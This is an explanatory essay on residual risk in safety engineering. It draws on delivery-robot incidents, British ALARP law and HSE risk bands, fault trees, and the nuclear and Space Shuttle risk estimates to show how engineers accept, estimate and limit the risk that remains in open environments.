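# Accepting residual risk in AI safety engineering: reducing danger in environments that cannot be fully specified

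## What it means for risk to remain

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a system's safety measures are in place. Engineers who build aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices look for the ways a system could do harm, reduce the danger, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for whatever they missed. They rarely promise that no accident will happen. This process is harder to apply to AI. Nobody can fully specify what a machine-learned model should do, so its mistakes are hard to predict, and many such models run in environments their designers cannot fully describe.

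Delivery robots are a small example of the problem. They carry food and groceries along pavements at about walking pace and cross roads on their own. One operator, Starship Technologies, has 2,700 robots in seven countries and has completed more than nine million deliveries, according to company figures in Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*.

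### Hazards and risks

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, gives the example of a pavement robot "going too fast while not recognizing pedestrians". The robot does no harm in this state if the street is empty, but it crashes if somebody is in the way. Several faults could cause the hazard, including a wrong prediction from the model that detects pedestrians, a bug in the speed controller or a brake failure. Engineers can search for such causes by starting from a component and asking what its failure would lead to, or by starting from the crash and working backwards.

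Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers usually rank risks by multiplying the two, and rough grades such as "unlikely" and "severe" are normally enough to decide what to fix first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot's software mistakes a red signal for a green one once in 10,000 crossings, and that a vehicle is close enough to make this dangerous on one crossing in 50. A dangerous encounter then happens once in 500,000 crossings. The engineers add a radar that stops the robot when something large approaches, and the radar misses one vehicle in 100. Now the encounter happens once in 50 million crossings, provided that the camera and the radar fail independently. The residual risk is this likelihood combined with the injuries such an encounter would cause. It is small, but a fleet that makes 100,000 crossings a day would still have one dangerous encounter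 about every 500 days.

The radar is a mitigation, which makes harm from a hazard rarer or less severe. Elimination removes the hazard. Suppose a motor closes the robot's lid and can trap a customer's fingers. A sensor in the rim would mitigate this hazard by making such injuries rarer. Removing the motor and letting customers close the lid by hand would eliminate it, because the lid could no longer shut by itself, whatever the software does.

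Most hazards cannot be eliminated without giving up much of a system's usefulness. A robot that shares a pavement with people will sometimes bump into one of them. At Arizona State University, a delivery robot knocked over an employee after "abruptly changing direction", according to a police report cited in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Lower speeds, softer edges and better detection would all help, but the only way to eliminate the hazard is to keep the robots away from people, which would prevent most deliveries.

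Other hazards depend on what people outside the company do. For example, a driver who turns without looking can hit a robot on a crossing. The robot's designers cannot control how drivers behave, so they have to make assumptions about it. If those assumptions are wrong, the robot can be hit even when it works exactly as designed.

Risk also remains from hazards that nobody listed. In Chicago in late summer 2026, several Coco delivery robots rerouted at the same moment as they left their station and clogged a pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error, ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco's engineers may have listed this hazard, but examining one robot part by part would have been unlikely to reveal it, because the blockage involved several robots.

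A collision in Tallinn is harder to classify. At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports Starship's explanation that night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals had together caused the robot to misread the light.

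Much of this was foreseeable. *Safety* lists poor lighting among the standard reasons a vision model makes mistakes with traffic signs, and a robot had already struck the wheel of a turning Tallinn bus in April 2020, without injuring anyone. The particular combination of advertisement, darkness and signals was less obvious. It was also less obvious that people standing inside the bus would be the ones hurt, because a team that counts the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers around its robot could easily forget them. The press reports do not establish whether Starship had considered either possibility, so Tallinn is at best a candidate for the unlisted hazard.

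### Chance, known gaps and unknown unknowns

These cases involve different kinds of ignorance, and they call for different remedies.

Some of the remaining risk is chance. When the robot misreads a signal, there may or may not be a bus coming. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty, and *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) treats it as irreducible for a given choice of probabilistic model. With more data, the team can better estimate how often a bus comes past, but it still can't predict whether one is coming this time. In a large enough fleet, rare events also happen regularly. If something goes wrong once in a million deliveries on average, nine million deliveries should produce about nine cases, and the probability of having none is roughly one in 8,000.

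Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so learning more reduces it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that calculates its speed from the rotation of its wheels, so it needs to know their diameter. Its estimate is poor just after starting and improves with every measurement on the road. For a delivery robot, the missing knowledge might be how often its cameras fail to detect a sheet of glass at dusk. Robots have driven into glass bus shelters in Chicago and Valence, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), whose AI-generated summary attributes the crashes to navigation failures. A team that has identified this gap can reduce it by testing the cameras on glass at dusk.

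The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* adds that chance and lack of knowledge are sometimes hard to tell apart, but that this is not crucial because engineers can quantify both and combine them in one estimate of risk. That seems right for sources of harm that engineers have identified, but it does not help with unknown unknowns, which are sources of harm that nobody has thought of. No estimate includes them, so an estimate can look precise and still be far too low. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* puts roughly this problem in a separate category, ontological uncertainty. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, discusses it under the name of black swans, "essentially unpredictable unknowns" that matter because of their high impact.

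A hazard can move from one kind to another. Suppose that nobody at Starship had thought about lit advertisements beside signals until the crash. The engineers can now photograph such junctions at night and measure how often the software gets them wrong. The unknown unknown has become a known gap, and once they have measured the error rate, the remaining risk is mostly chance. However, this process usually starts only after somebody has been hurt or nearly hurt.

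### Why an open environment always leaves some

An environment is open if nobody can list in advance all the situations that could arise in it. A pavement is open, while a fenced warehouse is fairly closed because its owner decides what comes through the door.

Part of the reason is the number of possible situations. If a crossing is described by 20 features, such as the weather, the light and the type of signal, and each feature has five possible values, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Even if every delivery met a new combination, nine million deliveries would cover only about one in ten million of them. The gap is less serious than it looks, because most of the combinations are harmless and engineers can treat similar ones as a group.

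The bigger weakness is the list of features. A team that left "lit advertisement near the signal" off the list would still miss it after working through all 95 trillion combinations. Streets also change after the list is finished, as new vehicles, new signs and other companies' robots appear.

A specification can list the right objects and still miss a hazard. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical self-driving car passing a row of parked vehicles. Its specification includes pedestrians and parked vehicles but omits the hidden space between two of those vehicles, from which a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Because the fault is in the description of the world, it would exist whether the car ran on machine learning or hand-written rules. Once the analysts notice the omission, they can add hidden areas to the car's model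 of its surroundings and to its training data. Nolte and colleagues conclude that in an open world engineers can mitigate residual risk but never fully eliminate it.

Some delivery robots may operate for their whole working lives without meeting a hazard their makers didn't foresee. But the makers can't rule one out, because they have no complete list of possible hazards.

### Limiting where the system works

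Designers can choose how much of the open world to take on. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. For a delivery robot, it might be pavements at least a metre and a half wide, no ice, a top speed of six kilometres an hour, and only crossings with working signals. The robot has to cope with conditions inside the domain, and the operator should not run it outside the domain. Nolte and colleagues value the domain mainly as a place to write down assumptions, where other people can check and correct them later.

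After the crash, Starship did something close to redrawing its domain. It routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record. It also announced software changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* page. Avoiding the junction eliminates the hazard only there, so the software changes are presumably meant to address other junctions with bright advertisements.

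A system can also become more dangerous without leaving its domain. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the situations in which engineers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. Suppose a team trains and tests its signal recognition on summer evenings, then sends the robots out in November. The domain allows darkness, so the robots are still within it, but the error rate from the summer tests no longer applies. If the misreading rate in the invented example above rises from one in 10,000 crossings to one in 500, the dangerous encounter that happened every 500 days now happens every 25. Such a shift is easy to miss unless somebody tracks the error rate, because each trip may look normal.

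### Accepting a risk and ignoring it

Somebody still has to decide whether the robots go out. Accepting a residual risk means making that decision with reasons, a date for review, and an owner, a person who answers for the decision and has the power to reverse it. The risk is ignored if the robots go out without anyone having decided. The danger on the pavement is the same either way, and until something goes wrong, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the risk was accepted or ignored.

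In the robot's case, a head of safety might accept low-speed bumps in one district for six months. *Safety* suggests a possible reason, which is that such a robot may be safe enough if its makers can demonstrate that accidents are rare and much less frequent than those human operators cause. The head of safety would review the decision after six months, or sooner if someone were injured. Similarly, Nolte and colleagues say that developers must reassess a risk and update the system if evidence from the field shows they underestimated it, and that in severe cases the company should be able to ground the whole fleet.

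Unknown unknowns fit this scheme badly, because nobody can give reasons for accepting a danger that nobody has thought of. The owner can only accept the decision to operate in an open environment, on terms that limit the damage from a surprise: few robots at first, close monitoring, and a way to stop them quickly. After the Tallinn crash, Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that "exceptional situations do occur" (Wilkins, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, 2026). That is true of any machine on a public street, and whether Starship had accepted the risk or ignored it depends on what the company decided before the crash.

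An owner who wants to give good reasons must decide how much risk may remain. One influential standard, from British law, is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Developers of the most capable AI models now write documents called safety cases to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The owner must also decide which risks to control directly, since money spent on reading signals better can't also be spent on a radar that would stop the robot when a reading is wrong.

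The Tallinn crash shows how hard it can be to decide where the designer's responsibility ends. Starship built and ran the robot, but other people put up the advertisement and set the signals, and the passengers who fell were on a bus that Starship didn't run. Accounts of what happened after the crash also differ. The city's transport company alleged that the robot left the scene before the police came, while Starship said its data showed the robot waiting for several minutes at a safe spot beside the road.

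## 1949 to the 1980s: rules for how much risk may be left

*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) gave British law its test for how much risk an employer may leave in place. The case concerned the death of Joseph Edwards, a timberman who propped up underground passages at Marine Colliery in South Wales. He died when rock fell from the side of a travelling road, a passage that miners use to get to and from their work. The rock had a hidden flaw, which miners called a "glassy slant", and that part of the road had no artificial supports.

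The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to do better. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, still quotes Lord Justice Asquith's interpretation of those words in the Court of Appeal. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

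The Coal Board lost. Its officials had never asked whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the roads already had supports, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a legal charity's summary of the case. The Board did not have to support every road it owned. The case was decided on the point that only some roads needed support, according to the encyclopedia article *Edwards v National Coal Board*, so the Board should have worked out which ones. Nobody could see the flaw that killed Edwards, but the Board knew that roads sometimes collapse and had ignored the risk. If its officials had weighed the cost of supporting that road and found it enormous, they might have won.

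### Three bands of risk

Parliament used the same qualification in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists prefer "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE applies the same tests to both phrases. Writers on AI safety have since borrowed the rule.

ALARP sets no upper limit on risk, so an employer could leave a very dangerous job as it was if making it safer cost enough. HSE addressed this in 1988 with a document on nuclear power stations that set limits on the risk to any one person. In the 1992 edition, HSE noted that the approach was spreading to other major industrial risks, and HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to work hazards in general.

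| Band | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | The employer must keep the risk ALARP and review it |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more |

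The limit for the public is ten times stricter because others impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". The upper limits are still generous, since someone who worked for 40 years at the workers' limit would have about a 4% chance of being killed by the job. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000, for example, the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying. Most disputes are therefore about the middle band, where the decision depends on weighing risk against sacrifice.

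Even when the risk to each person is low, a single accident can kill many people, so HSE sets a separate limit for such accidents. At any single major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years. The limit is based on a political decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a cluster of industrial installations to be just tolerable after improvements.

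HSE wrote all these figures as guidelines for its own decisions and warned against treating them as rigid benchmarks. Companies use them widely anyway, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. One easy mistake is to stop reducing a risk once it falls into the tolerable band, because a risk in that band is tolerable only if it is also ALARP. Even in the lowest band, the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies.

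### An ALARP decision in numbers

In an invented example, a factory keeps a tank of flammable solvent. Its engineers estimate that the tank will explode once in 10,000 years and that the explosion would kill the ten people who work beside it. For £300,000 the company could switch to a process that needs no solvent. The factory has 25 years left to run.

Each worker's risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year. That is in the tolerable band, so the company has to ask whether to do more. Over 25 years, removing the tank would prevent 10 × 25 ÷ 10,000 = 0.025 deaths on average. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a workplace death at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is a monetary estimate of the loss of life itself, and the rest covers things like lost output. The benefit is 0.025 × £2,264,000, or £56,600, and the new process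 costs 5.3 times as much.

HSE explained in 2001 that a value like this describes what people will pay for small reductions in risk. It is not the price of a life, though it is easily mistaken for one. If an average person would pay £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, then 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one death among them.

The company still needs a disproportion factor, which is the number of times the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion becomes gross. The courts have never set one. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the company would have to spend up to £169,800. The new process costs more than that, so the company may keep the tank.

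If the tank would really explode three times in 10,000 years, the benefit rises to £169,800 and the most the company must spend rises to £509,400. The company then has to remove the tank, even though only the estimated explosion rate has changed. It would also have to remove the tank if the ten people were neighbours instead of workers. The original explosion rate would then put them right at the limit for the public, and a factor of 10 would require the company to spend up to £566,000.

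HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* addresses this weakness. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless a company has already used the most pessimistic value, HSE is not persuaded by a result that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this uncertainty. The factory's ratio of 5.3 is only 1.8 times the disproportion factor of 3, so an inspector could reasonably reject the first calculation.

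Rare disasters make the problem worse. HSE's example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with an estimated frequency of one in 100,000 years. At 2003 values, eliminating that risk for 25 years is worth £9,283, so even a factor of 10 would justify spending only about £93,000. That seems very little for preventing such an accident, and the result depends on the estimated frequency. No plant has run long enough for engineers to observe that frequency, so they have to calculate it from other evidence, as reactor engineers began to do on a large scale in the 1970s. A tenfold error in their estimate causes a tenfold error in the spending it justifies.

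HSE therefore doesn't let companies use these calculations to justify an intolerable risk, or to argue against established good practice unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective. Whether a particular company can afford a measure is also irrelevant. In most cases inspectors compare the company's precautions with good practice instead of using calculations.

The calculation also excludes unknown unknowns. HSE expects employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, although it makes an exception for some very unlikely events, such as a severe earthquake at a site where it could cause a catastrophe.

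Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has recently used the method on recommendations from accident investigators. After a collision at Salisbury, it decided that changing existing equipment that stops trains at red signals was not reasonably practicable and would not address the poor wheel grip identified in the investigation. After a derailment in Norfolk and a collision with a fallen tree in Dundee, it adopted the recommended improvements to how it manages trees and plants, because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) reports these decisions without the underlying figures, so outsiders can't tell how close they were.

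The word "gross" is still disputed. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a case about factory workers' hearing loss, a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. A government taskforce on nuclear regulation relied on this remark in 2025 when it recommended asking simply what is proportionate, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. If "proportionate" meant that costs could not exceed benefits, the factory could keep its tank even at the higher explosion rate. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and has asked a panel to report by June 2026 on how the nuclear industry uses HSE's bands, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that official clarifications of risk definitions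 were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

The United States may go further. Its nuclear regulator has proposed abolishing a related rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable". *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports one radiation physicist's view that the rule was a fair idea but in practice forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures.

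### Which measure to try first

ALARP sets the point at which an employer may stop reducing a risk, but not the order in which to try safety measures. Safety engineers first try to eliminate the hazard, then to substitute something less dangerous, then to isolate people from the hazard, then to control it with procedures, and only then to rely on protective gear. British rules on hazardous substances follow much the same order, and an employer may move down a step only when the step above is not reasonably practicable.

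For the solvent tank, the new process is elimination, and using a solvent that doesn't catch fire easily would be substitution. A blast wall would isolate the workers, a ban on welding near the tank would be a procedure, and flame-resistant clothing would be protective gear. The measures near the bottom depend on people doing the right thing every day. A welder can forget the ban, and a worker can leave the jacket off in hot weather. The clothing also doesn't make an explosion any less likely.

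Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, made the best-known case for removing or reducing a hazard before adding equipment to control it. In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people. A temporary pipe had failed and released tens of tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The plant held so much of it because only a small part reacted on each pass and the rest had to go round again. In *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978), Kletz argued that engineers were too quick to accept large stocks of dangerous material and then add equipment to control them. He said they should first ask whether they could use less of it, use something safer, or use it at a lower temperature and pressure.

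Kletz argued that alarms and valves can fail, and that somebody has to test and maintain them for as long as the plant runs, whereas a stock that has been removed needs no maintenance. He also argued that a smaller plant often needs less protective equipment and can be cheaper to build. He later liked to use nitroglycerine as an example. Manufacturers once made it in reactors that held about a tonne, but better mixing sped up the process so much that a reactor holding about a kilogram could do the same job.

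Some hazards cannot be eliminated because they are inseparable from the product, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts that it may have to allow a more dangerous component when no safer one will work. Removing one hazard can also move the danger elsewhere. A factory with a smaller tank may need more lorry deliveries, and a fan that draws fumes out of a workshop may blow them at the neighbours. HSE weighs the added risk to the neighbours against the benefit to the workers.

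Replacing a process costs much less during design than in a working factory, so an old plant can meet the ALARP test with more residual risk than a new one. If designers consider eliminating a hazard only after the plant is running, the cost may be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, even though elimination would have been easy a few years earlier.

### Looking for the level people accept

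HSE justifies setting the boundary of the lowest band at one in a million mainly by comparing it with other risks people face. People face an average risk of death from all causes of about one in 100 a year, and they willingly use gas, electricity and aeroplanes, which carry risks of around one in a million or more.

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, had tried to make this kind of comparison systematic. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr assumed that society had found by trial and error a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. If so, accident statistics should show how much risk people would accept from a new technology. Starr estimated deaths per person per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, smoking, driving and flying, and compared them with the benefit in dollars. For a voluntary activity, Starr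 took the benefit to be roughly what a participant spent on it.

Starr found that people accepted risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones that brought similar benefits. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit went with about eight times the risk. Part of the evidence came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their hourly wages. Starr also suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

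Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues doubted that behaviour reveals which risks people find acceptable, because people may not know the risks they run and can only choose among the options that the market and the law give them. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they directly questioned 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and members' spouses, in Eugene, Oregon. Some rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and others rated the benefits. All then judged whether each one's current level of risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be. They also rated each risk on nine qualities, including how voluntary, familiar and dreaded it was.

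The participants thought most of the risks were too high. Their ratings of current risk were only weakly related to their ratings of benefit, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already struck an acceptable balance. A link appeared only after the researchers adjusted each risk to the level participants called acceptable, which was higher for more beneficial activities.

They also allowed more risk when it was voluntary, as Starr had found, and when it was familiar, well understood or under the control of the people exposed. These qualities tend to go together. Skiing is voluntary, familiar and partly under the skier's control, and nuclear power is none of these for the people who live near a reactor. Starr's factor of 1,000 may therefore reflect several of these qualities at once. The nine qualities mostly fell into two groups. One ranged from old, voluntary and well-understood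 risks to new, involuntary and poorly understood ones. The other concerned how likely an accident was to be fatal, and dread belonged mainly to this group.

The survey is good evidence against using a single number for every kind of risk, although its 76 respondents came from one civic organisation and can't represent a whole country. They could also say that cars should be safer without having to pay for it, whereas Starr's data came from people who were spending their own money or risking their own lives. HSE's later rules allow for the differences the survey found. HSE asks companies to take account of society's greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. In 2001 it also valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual figure, because it believed that people would pay more to avoid one.

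### Tolerating a risk and consenting to it

A more basic objection to inferring acceptance from behaviour is that people can put up with a risk without consenting to it. A miner in a valley with one large employer takes the job because there is little other work. A family living beside a chemical plant may have been there before it was built, or may be unable to afford to move. Starr's wage figures show what pay miners accepted for working underground, but they can't show whether the miners thought the bargain was fair.

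HSE concedes much of this. It uses "tolerable" to describe society's willingness to live with a risk in return for benefits, which does not mean that the risk is "acceptable" or that everyone exposed would agree to it. The usual reply is that a modern society could not run on individual consent. If everyone who might be harmed had a veto, there would be no roads or power lines, and going without them is dangerous too. Electricity kills people every year, but it saves many more by powering lifts, lights and life-support machines.

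This reply justifies imposing some risks, but people still haven't agreed to them, so something has to take the place of their consent. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Benefits to society as a whole would not be enough. HSE's upper limits partly meet this condition, since they normally protect each person however much others would gain. The protection is weaker in the middle band, because a company can weigh a neighbour's risk against its own costs, and the neighbour may get nothing from the plant.

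HSE's treatment of gas shows that averages can hide this sort of unfairness. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of being killed by a gas fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. But some landlords were skipping simple safety checks on their heaters to save money, and their tenants, many of them young, bore the risk, so HSE took enforcement action despite the low average risk.

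## 1975 to 2011: estimating rare failures, and what the estimates missed

Engineers estimate a rate as low as the solvent tank's one explosion in 10,000 years by starting from smaller failures that happen often enough to count. They call this probabilistic risk assessment, and they use it to work out what can go wrong, how likely that is and how bad the result would be. One of its main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

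### A fault tree for the solvent tank

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tank explodes only if solvent spills and a spark ignites it. Solvent spills if the tank overflows or the delivery hose splits. The tank overflows if the delivery pump fails to stop, which happens once in 20 years, and a separate shut-off valve then fails to close, which happens one time in 100. The hose splits once in 2,000 years. A spark ignites one spill in ten.

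| Event | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow: pump and valve both fail | 1/20 × 1/100 | Once in 2,000 years |
| Spill: overflow or split hose | 1/2,000 + 1/2,000 | Once in 1,000 years |
| Explosion: spill and spark | 1/1,000 × 1/10 | Once in 10,000 years |

In a fault tree, engineers multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen and add them where any one event is enough. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a pump that doesn't stop, and traces forward what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

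The multiplication in the first row is valid only if the pump and the valve fail independently. Suppose both rely on the same level sensor, which causes one in five of the pump's failures. Whenever the sensor sticks, the valve stays open too. The tank would then explode about once in 900 years, eleven times as often as the tree predicted, even though every failure rate in the tree was correct. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that analysts often derive such models directly from the design, so the models tend to leave out whatever the designers overlooked.

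### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first modern assessment of this kind to cover a whole technology in detail. It estimated that an American commercial reactor would suffer a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

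By the end of 2012, three accidents had melted reactor cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The world's commercial reactors had by then run for 15,080 reactor-years, so the rate was about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded analysis, find that this is about four times the earlier study's estimate. After the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the accidents, the observed rate was ten times the estimate.

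Three accidents is a small sample, and the study covered only American reactors. Even so, if its estimate had held worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4%. The causes are more informative than the count. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked instruments that would have shown the operators what was happening, a problem the study had left out of its calculation. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Of the three, Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's estimate, so the study may have been roughly right about the accidents it considered.

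### The design basis and Fukushima

An older method let reactor designers deal with rare events without calculating a probability for every accident. They chose a set of events the plant had to withstand, called the design basis, and left out rarer or worse ones. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how this makes an endless list of possibilities manageable. Engineers pick a worst case of each kind, such as the largest credible tsunami, and show that the plant survives it, so they can assume it survives smaller ones.

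The weakness is that somebody has to decide which events are "credible", and a plant may have very little protection against events just beyond that limit. A sea wall stops every wave up to its height, but a slightly higher wave can flood everything behind it.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Within an hour, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, which was designed for one of about 6 metres. The plant had several generators in case one failed, but sea water from the same wave disabled nearly all of them and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

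Engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, had foreseen that such a wave was possible. In 2008, they used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers treated the result as provisional and asked for more study, and the company had not strengthened the plant's defences by 2011. Benjamin and colleagues note that one accident can't show whether a risk was underestimated or the plant was unlucky. The 2008 calculation makes bad luck a much weaker explanation, because it gave the company evidence that it had set the plant's tsunami protection too low.

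Fukushima also shows the value of some protection against events more severe than a plant is designed for. One air-cooled generator survived the flood, and operators used it to keep two other reactors at the site safe. This protection did not depend on anyone having predicted the wave's height correctly.

A design basis works best when events can be ranked by severity, as tsunamis can. The pavement robot in Tallinn faced an unlucky combination of darkness, signals and an advertisement, which has no "largest credible" version. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly doubt that engineers could list worst cases for AI applications that cover enough of what might happen.

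### How dangerous was the Space Shuttle?

In January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the Space Shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the vehicle broke up with seven astronauts aboard. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, reports that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

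Feynman compared these figures with the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials had answered that these were uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

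Feynman also objected to managers using successful flights as evidence of safety. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor at all. The designers had not meant the rings to erode, and nobody understood why some eroded more than others.

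For the main engines, Feynman made a rough allowance for undiscovered problems. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied at least a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission, not counting known problems. NASA management's figure for the engines was 1 in 100,000.

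Formal estimates of the whole Shuttle's risk also varied a great deal, as Benjamin and colleagues' history of them shows.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Consultants, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Consultants, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house probabilistic assessment | 1 in 131 |
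| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full assessments after the loss of Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

The rough 1983 estimate, which drew on failure records, was closer to the later figures than the more elaborate 1998 estimate. In 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch.

NASA then used three decades of experience to recalculate the earlier risks. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the latest risk model to the Shuttle as it had been at important points in its history. It estimated the risk for the first flight, in 1981, at 1 in 12. A newspaper report quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives slightly worse odds of 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

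These figures are still model outputs, and the flight record can confirm them only roughly. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have lost two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. The chance of losing no more than one was about 27%, so the record is consistent with the recalculation. It fits management's figure much less well, because at 1 in 100,000 the chance of losing any Shuttle in 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000.

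### Allowing for risks missing from the estimate

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell noticeably only after accidents had shown engineers what the main dangers were. According to Benjamin and colleagues, redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, but the risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the vehicle. Hazards can therefore persist, and new ones can appear, during a string of successful flights.

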